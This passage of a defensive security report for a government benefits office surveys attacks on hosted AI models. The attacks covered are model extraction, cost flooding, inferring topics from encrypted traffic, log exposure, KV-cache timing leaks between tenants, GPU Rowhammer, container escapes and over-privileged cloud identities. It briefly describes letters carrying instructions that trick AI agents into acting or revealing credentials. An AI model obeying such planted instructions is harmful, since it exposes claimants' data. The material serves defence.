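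In query-based copying, also called model extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy has different weights but may do the same job. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Copying a narrow classifier, such as the office's check for incomplete evidence, would take far fewer exchanges than copying a general model's skills.

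Queries can sometimes recover a model's actual weights. Carlini and colleagues (2024) reconstructed one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using details about word probabilities that the service made available at the time. OpenAI later restricted those details. An agency can likewise return only the answer its users need, and it can limit requests per person. Limits per account do less against an attacker with thousands of accounts, so the office should tie public access to a verified claim.

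### Flooding and cost exhaustion

Attackers who want nothing from a model can still make it unavailable or expensive to run by sending inputs that make it do as much work as possible. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), calls these "energy-latency" attacks, and MITRE's ATLAS has a related entry called cost harvesting. If an ordinary request uses 2,000 tokens and the service accepts up to 100,000, one hostile request can cost as much as fifty ordinary ones while looking like only one.

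The office should therefore limit tokens as well as requests, and cap the number of tool calls that one question can start. A fixed monthly budget caps the bill, but an attacker who uses it up shuts the service down. With separate budgets for the public and for caseworkers, caseworkers could keep working after an attacker had used up the public budget. A defence can make the problem worse if it needs many more model calls, because one that needs 15 times as many also multiplies the cost of every hostile request.

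### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the approximate length of each message. Chat services usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so an observer on the network can see the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet. Different subjects tend to produce different patterns of sizes and times.

In November 2025, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or published Whisper Leak, an attack that infers a conversation's topic using only the sizes and timing of its encrypted packets. They asked 28 language models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the recorded traffic to recognise the money laundering conversations. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the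 share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).

The researchers also simulated an observer looking for one such conversation among 10,000. For many models, every conversation that the classifier flagged was on the topic, and it still caught at least 5% of those it was looking for. This would be enough for a government that wanted a list of people to investigate. But 11,700 unrelated questions are too few to measure such a low error rate precisely. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as

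3 / 11,700 ≈ 0.026%

or between two and three false alarms per 10,000 conversations. The observer's list could then contain more innocent people than real targets. The attack also has to be trained for a topic in advance and cannot read the conversation.

By the time the study appeared, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, so its size reveals less. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

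An agency should ask its model operator which of these protections are active on the service it uses. It can also turn off streaming so that an observer sees only the total length and delay, but users then have to wait for the full answer. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the traffic from a hotel's network but not from anyone watching the connection where the traffic leaves the VPN. The risk is probably small for a benefits office but more serious for diplomats or investigators working on a network that a foreign government controls.

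### Logs as a target

The inference log already combines prompts, documents and users' names, so an attacker who can read it needs none of these techniques. Copies can end up in a monitoring product, a developer's test folder and the operator's abuse-review system, none of which has the access rules that determine which cases a caseworker may see.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. Anyone who found the database could also have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone else had found it before Wiz did.

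The intruder in such a case would not have needed to know anything about AI, and the model's safeguards would all have been irrelevant. As the secret keys show, logs collect whatever passes through a system. Software should remove passwords and keys before it writes a log entry, because a thief could otherwise use a stolen log to get into the live service.

An attacker can also write to the log by using the service. If the security team uses a language model to search its logs, that model may follow an instruction in a claimant's letter, even if the service's own model ignored it, and would do so with the security team's permissions. The model that searches the logs should have no tools that can change or delete entries.

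### How long to keep them

Keeping logs for a shorter time limits how much a thief can take. If the office produces 2,000 summaries a day, a log kept for 30 days holds about 60,000 exchanges, while one kept for 30 months holds about 1.8 million.

Investigators need more than 30 days of logs. Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot after it was reported, and a customer checking for earlier misuse would have needed logs from that whole period. Those logs also had to show which documents Copilot retrieved, because the attack email told Copilot not to cite it and a record of questions and answers alone might not have identified it. White House memorandum M-21-31 (2021) required US agencies to keep many types of security log for 12 months in searchable form and for another 18 months in cold storage. It came out before chatbots were common in government,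 so each agency has to decide how far it applies to the text of prompts.

Records law can also require agencies to keep logs. A US agency may not destroy a federal record except under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and an exchange with a model that helps to explain a decision on someone's benefits could well be such a record. These exchanges can also be disclosed in response to access requests. In March 2025, New Scientist used the United Kingdom's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

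A court can also override a vendor's promise to delete prompts. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the company had to keep saving new ones until late September. OpenAI said the order did not cover its enterprise customers or those whose contracts provided for no retention. An agency worried about this exposure should therefore get a contract under which the vendor never stores prompts, rather than one that promises to delete them later.

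The office can meet most of these demands by separating what it now keeps in one place. It can put any summary that a caseworker relied on into the claimant's file, where the usual permissions and retention period apply. The security log can then hold the time, the user, the model version and the identifiers and hashes of the retrieved documents for 30 months, without their text. Full prompts and answers can stay for perhaps 60 days in an encrypted store that two people must agree to open. The office needs a way to suspend deletion from that store when an investigation, lawsuit or access request begins. An investigator who starts after the prompts are deleted can still find out which letter the assistant retrieved before it misbehaved, and can open that letter in the case file if the office still holds it. She will not have the exact wording of the prompt, so the office's security and records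 staff should agree on how long to keep prompts before the service opens.

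## Leaks between tenants through shared inference caches

The model's server keeps some of the results of processing each prompt in memory for a while, so it can reuse them if another request begins with the same text. These results may remain there after an office deletes the prompt from its log. If tenants share that memory, one may be able to find out what another has sent by timing the responses to its own requests.

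### Why a server keeps intermediate results

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For every token in the prompt, the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again each time it produces a new token. The KV cache stores these lists so the server does not have to recompute them.

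A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can process that opening once and use the results for both. This technique, called prefix caching, suits applications that put the same instructions at the start of every prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the saving for a 2,119-token opening on an Nvidia A100 GPU running a model with 7 billion parameters. The first token of the response took 149.6 milliseconds (ms) when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 ms when the opening was already in the cache.

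To find matching openings quickly, the server cuts each prompt into blocks and labels each block with a hash. In vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, a block is normally 16 tokens long. The labels form a chain:

h₀ = H(first block)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

H is the hash function. Each label depends on the one before it, so the label of the fourth block depends on all of the first 64 tokens. Changing one word in the first block changes every label in the prompt.

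Nothing in these formulas identifies the customer, so if the benefits office sends a prompt and another agency later sends one with the same opening, the labels match. The second agency's request then reuses the office's entries and returns its first token sooner, but the agency receives none of the office's text. Entries stay in the cache until the server needs the space. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers describe keeping them for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

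### From response time to another tenant's text

An attacker with an account on the same server guesses what another tenant has sent, submits the guess as a prompt and measures how long the first token takes to arrive. A quick response suggests that the text was already in the cache. If the attacker has not sent that text before, somebody else probably has. The attacker cannot identify the sender from the timing, and learns nothing if many customers use the same text.

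Guessing free text this way is infeasible with 16-token blocks. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ different blocks. A form is much easier to guess because the attacker may already know most of the wording.

Suppose the office's prompts follow a fixed form, and the only thing the attacker doesn't know in one block is a clinic code with 1,000 equally likely values. The attacker also knows everything before that block. If each measurement is perfect, trying the codes one by one takes on average

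(1 + 2 + … + 1,000) / 1,000 = 500.5

or about 500 distinct guesses. If entries last five minutes, the attacker needs to make about 100 guesses a minute. Confirming a suspicion is easier still. Someone who wants to know whether the office has just handled a letter from one particular psychiatric clinic needs only one guess.

The order of the form's fields matters too. If a random claim number came before the clinic code, the attacker would have to guess both, because the number changes every label after it.

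Measurement is never perfect, and the attacker cannot check a doubtful result by repeating the guess, because the first attempt puts the guess into the cache and makes the second quick whether or not the office ever sent that text. False alarms matter more when fewer of the candidates are in the cache. Sun and Xiao's method wrongly reported a hit less than 0.61% of the time. By their calculation, a reported hit would be right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 was in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 was.

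### What the attacks achieved in the laboratory

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack called PromptPeek on SGLang, another open-source server, running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on one A100. PromptPeek uses the order of responses instead of timing them. SGLang prioritised waiting requests that matched more of the cache, so a correct guess was answered before the wrong ones. The attacker used a second model to suggest likely next tokens and rebuilt the prompt one token at a time.

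When the attacker knew the template, PromptPeek recovered the user's input 99% of the time, counting partial recovery as success. The rate was 98% for recovering an unknown template and 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. With a known template, PromptPeek recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in a total of 60 requests. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the server scheduled requests and, for simplicity, that the attacker's guessing model was the same as the target model. They simulated the users, each of whom sent about 13 requests an hour.

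In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three other published attacks against undefended SGLang servers. The table gives the percentage of targets recovered within 10,000 guesses.

| Attack | What it recovers | DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | One token from 467 candidates, by timing | 92.4 | 33.4 | 6.2 |
| InputSnatch | A name and a medical condition, from 500 of each, by timing | 59.4 | 34.2 | 0.0 |
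| OptiLeak | Sensitive tokens, by response order | 68.8 | 81.8 | 67.6 |

The two timing attacks worked better on larger models, which take longer to process a prompt and so have a bigger timing gap between cache hits and misses. An agency that moves to a larger model may therefore make this leak easier to exploit.

### How competing load affects reliability

A busy server delays requests for reasons unrelated to the cache. In September, Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, examined how much this hampers an attacker. The main tests used a live vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia GB10. Real users were on the server throughout, and Abu Bakar added artificial ones, called workers, to increase the load. The strength of the timing signal was

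d = (mean time of misses − mean time of hits) / standard deviation

A value of zero means hits and misses take equally long on average. The table shows results from twelve runs at each load level.

| Workers added | d | Pairs in which the hit was faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% |

Most of the signal disappeared with the first two workers, and the further declines were too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier pilot with five runs at each of two load levels, the signal fell similarly, from 1.13 with no workers to 0.21 with four. A third experiment varied the length of the workers' requests. The signal was weak in every case, but a single worker sending short requests made it far more erratic, strong in some runs and reversed in others.

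In the fourth experiment, the share of each measurement that overlapped with a worker's request explained little of the variation between loaded runs. The fifth experiment covered eight levels of overlap in 120 runs. The attacker's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.650 with no workers to 0.531 at about 61% overlap, then rose to 0.574 when overlap was nearly complete. Variation in the number of simultaneous requests during a measurement best predicted an unreliable signal. A steady load may delay cache hits and misses about equally, while a burst may delay only one of them, but Abu Bakar could not observe the server's scheduler to confirm this.

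The sixth experiment alternated between three load levels to check whether changes in real traffic over the day had caused the pattern. The order stayed the same. In the seventh, the drop reappeared (from 3.42 to 0.51) on vLLM running across two machines. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because other work was already using the same GPUs.

These figures would make the clinic code much harder to find. An AUC of 0.650 means that 35% of the time, a miss looks more like a hit than a real hit does. If the attacker tried all 1,000 codes once, about 350 wrong codes would look more promising than the right one, and at an AUC of 0.531, about 470 would.

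Abu Bakar also calculated what an attacker would gain by taking an odd number of measurements, *k*, and accepting the majority result. If each is right with probability *p*, then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from (k + 1)/2 to k

With nine measurements, accuracy rises from 69.5% to 89.5% on the server without workers, from 52.5% to 56.2% at 61% overlap, and from 58.4% to 69.9% at nearly full overlap. These figures assume independent errors and a fresh test each time, which is hard to arrange when every guess enters the cache.

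Even so, Abu Bakar warns against treating load as a defence. The office does not control other customers' traffic, and an attacker can wait for a quiet period. Better measurement can also recover much of what load hides. Sun and Xiao noticed that the server processes requests in steps and limits the work in each. When a guess hits, the server skips some work, so every request queued behind it finishes earlier. The attacker can therefore send other requests around the guess and time them. On an otherwise idle server, a 1,024-token hit made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms sooner.

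Sun and Xiao score an attack by its advantage:

advantage = P(attacker reports a hit | hit) − P(attacker reports a hit | miss)

An attacker's advantage is scored from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. The experiments replayed recorded traffic on vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an Nvidia L40S GPU. At a quarter and half of the server's capacity, timing the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. Watching the other requests gave at least 0.98 from a single guess. Abu Bakar's results therefore apply to only one way of reading the leak, and an agency should not treat them as a limit on what an attacker can learn.

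The stronger method still needs a complete candidate text, which has to be fairly long on a loaded server. The tests under load used at least 256 tokens. The clinic code affects only one 16-token block unless a long stretch of known wording follows it, so a passage from a standard medical report would be a better target. In one test, the attacker knew when a user had asked a question and had to pick which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing.

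### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence gives each tenant a separate cache. A server can do this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, first block)

Every later label also depends on the salt, so two tenants' labels do not match even if their prompts are identical. The drawback is that the server must process and store a prompt opening once for each tenant that uses it.

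Addagada's design, KVGov, computes the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret held by the server. A second version would add the salt only where private text begins, so tenants could still share the standing instructions before it. Addagada evaluated the defence only in simulation and estimated the second version's performance without measuring it.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, which is designed to keep every new cache entry private until a series of detectors clears it for sharing. Simple rules check for things such as telephone numbers, a small model checks for less obvious personal information, and a larger model handles doubtful cases. If a shared entry later receives a suspicious burst of requests, SafeKV makes it private again.

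CacheSolidarity records who created each block. It allows the first hit from another tenant, then flags the block and cuts later hits short.

Yan and Zhang's own defence, Mirage, keeps one shared cache and detects guessing by counting how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first continuation gets a normal response, but a second one soon afterwards triggers a delay that makes cache hits look like slow misses.

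| Defence | Leakage | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or salts | At most 1.0% of targets recovered in Yan and Zhang's tests | First token 44–46% later on their largest model |
| KVGov | No successful attacks in simulation | Keeps an estimated 93% of the saving if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are shared, 63% if 1,500 are |
| SafeKV | At most 2.0% of targets recovered in Yan and Zhang's tests | Little on public text; up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolated caches in Chu and colleagues' tests |
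| CacheSolidarity | Advantage of about 0.98 on the first shared hit, and 0.97–0.98 from the flags | Loses reuse after the first shared hit; Sun and Xiao tested leakage, not speed |
| Mirage | At most 0.4% of targets recovered | First token within 1.5% of normal on public text; 418 ms instead of about 150 ms for sensitive text under attack |

The delay from using separate caches depends heavily on the model and the traffic. When Chu and colleagues isolated individual users, they measured a delay of 2.3–8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% across their three datasets. An agency-wide cache should add less delay, because its users could still share their common instructions.

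Mirage's low leakage score covers only attacks that need many guesses. An attacker who wants to confirm one suspicion needs a single guess, and by default Mirage does not delay the first one. It also keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so someone with several accounts gets several undelayed guesses. Yan and Zhang offer a stricter setting that delays even the first sensitive request, but it also slows honest users.

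### Why hiding cache hits has limits

In November, Sun and Xiao argued that a defence cannot both let tenants benefit from a shared cache and completely hide its hits. Even if the defence delays the response to a guess, the cache hit still saves the server time, so the requests behind it are served sooner. They did not test Mirage, but their argument seems to apply to it, because Mirage deliberately lets the GPU do other work while it delays a response.

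On an idle server, random delays had to average 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. Delays that long would cancel a saving of roughly a tenth of a second, such as the one Addagada measured.

The general argument is that any benefit a tenant can observe is also a signal. Suppose an attacker can distinguish a hit from a miss with an advantage of at most ε, and *k* other accounts have sent the shared text. Sun and Xiao prove that

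benefit to a tenant ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range of whatever the tenant cares about. If that is response time capped at one second, five other accounts have sent the text, and ε is 0.01, sharing can save the tenant at most 50 ms on average. If ε is zero, the tenant gains nothing. The provider can still save energy by skipping the work, provided that it releases every response as late as it would have without sharing.

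The proof covers a worst case in which the attacker may find the server idle. It does not show that every small leak is usable, and Sun and Xiao measured no commercial service. Their attack also worked less well when several servers shared the load. With four servers, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text was 0.60 to 0.71, even when the system sent matching requests to the same server. Sun and Xiao conclude that parties that do not trust each other should have separate caches and share only text whose use is not sensitive. This is still sound advice for an agency with medical records.

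### Whether government services share caches

OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks AI limit their caches to an organisation, workspace or account, according to documentation cited by Sun and Xiao. Fireworks gives timing attacks as a reason. These limits suggest that two agencies with separate accounts at one of these companies would not share a cache.

That documentation covers commercial interfaces and does not establish how any government edition works. A cloud provider may also run a vendor's model on its own inference software, with different settings. It is therefore unclear whether major government services share caches across customers, and an agency should ask its operator to state in writing who can share its cache. An agency that runs vLLM itself can set the cache salt.

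The agency can also test the boundary with two accounts of its own, by sending invented passages from one, then sending the same passages from the other and timing the responses. The test needs repeated comparisons; an earlier audit method listed by Sun and Xiao used 250 samples per test. Abu Bakar's results suggest testing when load is low, because heavy load could hide a shared cache.

### Isolation between agencies and within one

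A cache limited to one account separates agencies only if each has its own account. If a central government technology office buys access to a model and offers it to twenty departments through one account, the provider treats them as a single customer. The departments may then share a cache, even though the provider's documentation is accurate. Sun and Xiao report finding commercial resellers that merged their clients' identities in this way. To separate the departments, the central office would have to pass a different salt for each one, if the provider accepts salts.

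Separate accounts for each agency do not protect users within an agency from each other. A benefits caseworker who can prompt the model might test whether a colleague has recently summarised a letter about a neighbour. The case system would not let her open the file, but a shared cache could confirm her guess about its contents.

The office could use a different salt for each claimant's file. Staff who may open the file would share its cache entries, and other staff could not test for them. The application would have to check that the caseworker may open the file before using its salt, and caseworkers must not be able to choose the salt.

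Giving each file its own salt need not add much computation. vLLM adds its salt at the start of the prompt, so the server would have to process the standing instructions again for each file. If that added 117 ms, as on Addagada's hardware, to each of the 2,000 daily summaries, it would take less than four minutes of GPU time a day. Each separate copy of the instructions also uses memory, at roughly 1 MB per token by Wu and colleagues' estimate, or about 2 GB for 2,000 tokens. The server can discard old copies when it needs the space. The extra memory might be harder to provide in a service with thousands of simultaneous users, which could limit per-file salts to its most sensitive cases.

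## Attacks between tenants through GPUs and the cloud control plane

Giving each tenant its own cache stops attackers from using cache response times to learn about another tenant's data, but tenants may still share the GPU, the rest of the machine and the provider's control plane. A weakness in any of these is more serious because it can let an attacker read or change the data itself.

### Four ways to share an accelerator

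In time-slicing, several customers' programs take turns on one GPU, often for a quarter of a second at a time, and their data may stay in the GPU's memory between turns. Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides one GPU into smaller units that run side by side. A provider can also attach a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, or reserve an entire server (a dedicated host) for one customer.

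| Arrangement | What tenants still share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The GPU, its memory and its driver; often the server's operating system | Page tables, which list the parts of memory each program may use |
| Hardware partitions | The chip and its firmware | Separate cores and memory channels for each partition |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | The server, and the GPU itself when the next customer gets it | The software that runs the virtual machines; clearing the GPU between customers |
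| Dedicated host | Buildings, networks and the control plane | Separate machines; the provider's account permissions |

Time-slicing suits small jobs because one small job would leave much of the GPU idle. It also relies on software to keep tenants apart more than the other arrangements do. An agency that calls a hosted model usually cannot see which arrangement the operator uses, so it has to ask.

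### How Rowhammer changes a neighbour's data

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading one row repeatedly drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The memory regularly restores the charge, but enough reads before it does so can flip a bit in those neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker uses this effect to corrupt memory they aren't allowed to access by reading only memory they are allowed to use.

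Repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. This workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also rent it out. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 reads of a single row between refreshes. The memory has a built-in defence that watches for heavily used rows, so the researchers spread their reads over many rows to overwhelm it. That left about 16,000 reads for each row, only just above the minimum, and they found eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested.

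One flip can be enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, a fraction and an exponent *e*:

weight = ± fraction × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵

The exponent has five bits, and the highest is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. On one image-recognition model, a single such flip reduced accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The researchers moved the victim's data up to 50 times to find a damaging position, which took about half an hour per model. Two of the four flips they tried changed a bit in the fraction instead and made almost no difference.

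The attack required the attacker and victim to share the GPU by time-slicing, with their data in the same section of memory. It also required the memory-management software to immediately reuse any space the attacker freed, and error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors, to be switched off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. They point out that hardware partitions and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode keep different tenants' data out of the same memory section, which would prevent this form of the attack.

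NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to enable ECC, and said the risk varied with the memory device, platform, design and settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Newer cards with ECC built into the memory chips turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which seems acceptable for an agency handling medical records.

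### From a damaged model to control of the machine

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took control of the GPU's memory on the same card, again without ECC. They placed one of the attacker's own page tables in a vulnerable spot, then flipped a bit in it. The altered entry gave the attacker's program access to a second page table, which the program could rewrite to reach any part of the GPU's memory.

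With that access, they stole secret keys from another program on the time-sliced GPU and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a widely used mathematics library, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the hash of the model file would not reveal the attack, because the weights were unchanged.

The attack then reached the server's operating system. A component called the IOMMU normally limits which parts of the server's memory a device can access. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, GPUBreach got around it through flaws in NVIDIA's driver and gained root, meaning full administrative control. The attack therefore threatens even a server with only one tenant if that tenant runs untrusted code. In a virtual machine with its own GPU, root would probably give the attacker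 control of only the virtual machine they had already rented.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 reward. They had also found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped both attacks. For each 16 bytes of data, it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. The first attacks flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

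*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changed that with a way to hammer the important rows much harder than the decoys. The table compares the three attacks on the A6000.

| Attack | Flips per GB with ECC off | ECC during the exploit | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Destroyed a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Read and changed all GPU memory; gained root |
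| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | Crashed the GPU about once an hour; gained root |

In the tests with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it silently miscorrected. Each detected error shut the GPU down until someone reset it. If a cloud provider needs 0.3 hours to restore the machine and the attacker can cause 23.5 crashes per day of hammering, the share of time lost is

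0.3 / (24/23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

or about five and a half hours a day. For a benefits office with a backlog, this could matter as much as a leak.

Taking over the machine was harder. The researchers spent about four days finding suitable bits, and the attack then took under two minutes. The silent error gave them root even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors left only 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped, and the attack that used them needed the IOMMU off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a takeover with ECC on for all four cards in the study, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000, with a single tenant. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

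NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted work. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for American researchers, warned its members that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem and told them to check shared systems with GDDR6 cards first. Monitoring helps, but Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

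These results do not show that a large government AI service is exposed. The researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most data-centre GPUs for large models use, or on newer GDDR6 cards. GPUThor's increase over the earlier attacks is a reason not to assume this will last. For now, an agency renting GDDR6 cards should insist on a whole GPU with ECC enabled. For HBM cards, a hardware partition is a defensible choice for moderately sensitive work.

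Models that run on ordinary processors have a similar problem. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked compressed models from another program on the same computer. Compression stores most weights at low precision but keeps a few small groups of numbers at high precision, and flipping a bit almost anywhere in those groups does a lot of damage. The median attack cut four language models' scores on a multiple-choice test from between 56% and 63% to 25%, the level of guessing. The attacker needed to know the model's structure but not its weights, so keeping an adapter secret would not help. Part of the method relied on a single Linux system handing memory from one program to another, and tenants in separate virtual machines would not ordinarily share a Linux system.

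### Escaping from a container

Many AI services run each customer's work in a container. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, which is supposed to keep them isolated from each other. To use the GPU, a container relies on software outside it, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit runs with full privileges on the machine, so a flaw in it can let code escape the container.

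Wiz, the security company that found DeepSeek's exposed database, described such a mistake in July 2025 and called it NVIDIAScape. The official entry is CVE-2025-23266, and NVIDIA rated it 9.0 out of 10. An attack would go as follows:

1. A customer gives the AI service a container to run, as customers normally do.
2. The container includes a hostile piece of code and a setting that asks programs to load it.
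3. As the container starts, a helper program from the toolkit wrongly picks up that setting.
4. The helper loads the hostile code outside the container, with full control of the machine.

The attacker could then read or change the data and models of every other customer on that machine. The hostile container's build file needed only three lines. The attack required far less skill than Rowhammer, so an agency should usually worry about container software before memory chips.

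NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Wiz, which sells products that look for such flaws, estimated that 37% of cloud environments had been vulnerable, although many of those would have had only one tenant on each machine. An agency that runs containers on rented machines has to install the fix itself, while one that uses a hosted service relies on the provider to install it.

Wiz recommends never relying on containers alone to separate tenants. If each tenant's containers run inside that tenant's own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside a machine that holds only their own work, and needs a second flaw, in the software that separates virtual machines, to reach another tenant.

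### When the provider's own identities are too powerful

A cloud provider's software also needs permissions. A training service, for example, must fetch a customer's data, start machines and save the finished model, so the provider gives it an identity that is allowed to do these things. An attacker who obtains that identity's credentials can do them too. If the provider uses the same identity for many customers instead of a separate one for each, the attacker may reach all of their data without breaking the separation between their machines.

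Research that Wiz published in July 2024 shows how an ordinary customer could attack SAP AI Core, a service that lets companies train and run models on SAP's infrastructure. The researchers started a normal training job and found that the service's network restrictions exempted one of its own system users. They took on that user's identity and reached SAP's internal network, where several services accepted requests from anyone who could connect. One revealed cloud access keys, others exposed customers' files, and another gave the researchers administrative control of the whole cluster of machines.

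With this control, Wiz's researchers could have read other customers' models, training data and passwords for outside cloud accounts, or altered the models. Wiz reported the problems in January 2024, and SAP finished fixing them in May, after the researchers had bypassed its first fix. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. SAP mistakenly treated its internal network as a trust boundary even though customers ran their own code inside it.

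In April 2024, Wiz described how it had exploited a comparable fault at Hugging Face, where customers were weakly separated from each other. The researchers uploaded a model in the pickle format, and the site's shared inference service ran the code inside it. They then obtained the identity of the underlying machine, which had enough rights for them to move towards other customers' models. In a separate service for hosting applications, they could write to a store of containers that customers shared, so an attacker could have replaced someone else's application. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the flaws. It continued to accept pickle files because so many developers use them, which makes it more important to isolate the code they contain from other customers.

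In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a finding about Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models and AI agents. Unit 42 deployed an AI agent that could obtain the credentials of the service agent Google creates for such work. A service agent is an account used by Google's software, not an AI agent. By default, its credentials allowed the AI agent to read everything in the customer's storage for that project and to download restricted software from Google's own repositories.

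Google revised its documentation to explain these accounts more clearly and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own with fewer permissions. Unit 42 crossed the boundary between customer and provider, but did not show one customer reading another's files. The default would still be dangerous for the benefits office, because an attacker who used a letter to trick an AI agent into revealing the credentials could then open case files, test sets and logs that the agent never needed.

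The office can list the provider's service accounts in its own project and remove permissions they don't use. It can put case files and tests in separate projects so no single account reaches both. It cannot inspect the identities the provider uses internally, so it needs evidence from the provider that each identity is limited to one customer and expires quickly.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

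The most serious publicly known compromise of a cloud control plane did not involve AI. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, assessed in a report published in April 2024 that the group was affiliated with the Chinese state. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

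They did not have to steal each victim's password. After someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a short record of who the user is, and signs it with a private key:

signature = Sign(private key, user and organisation)

The mail service checks the signature on a token and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge a validly signed token for any user.

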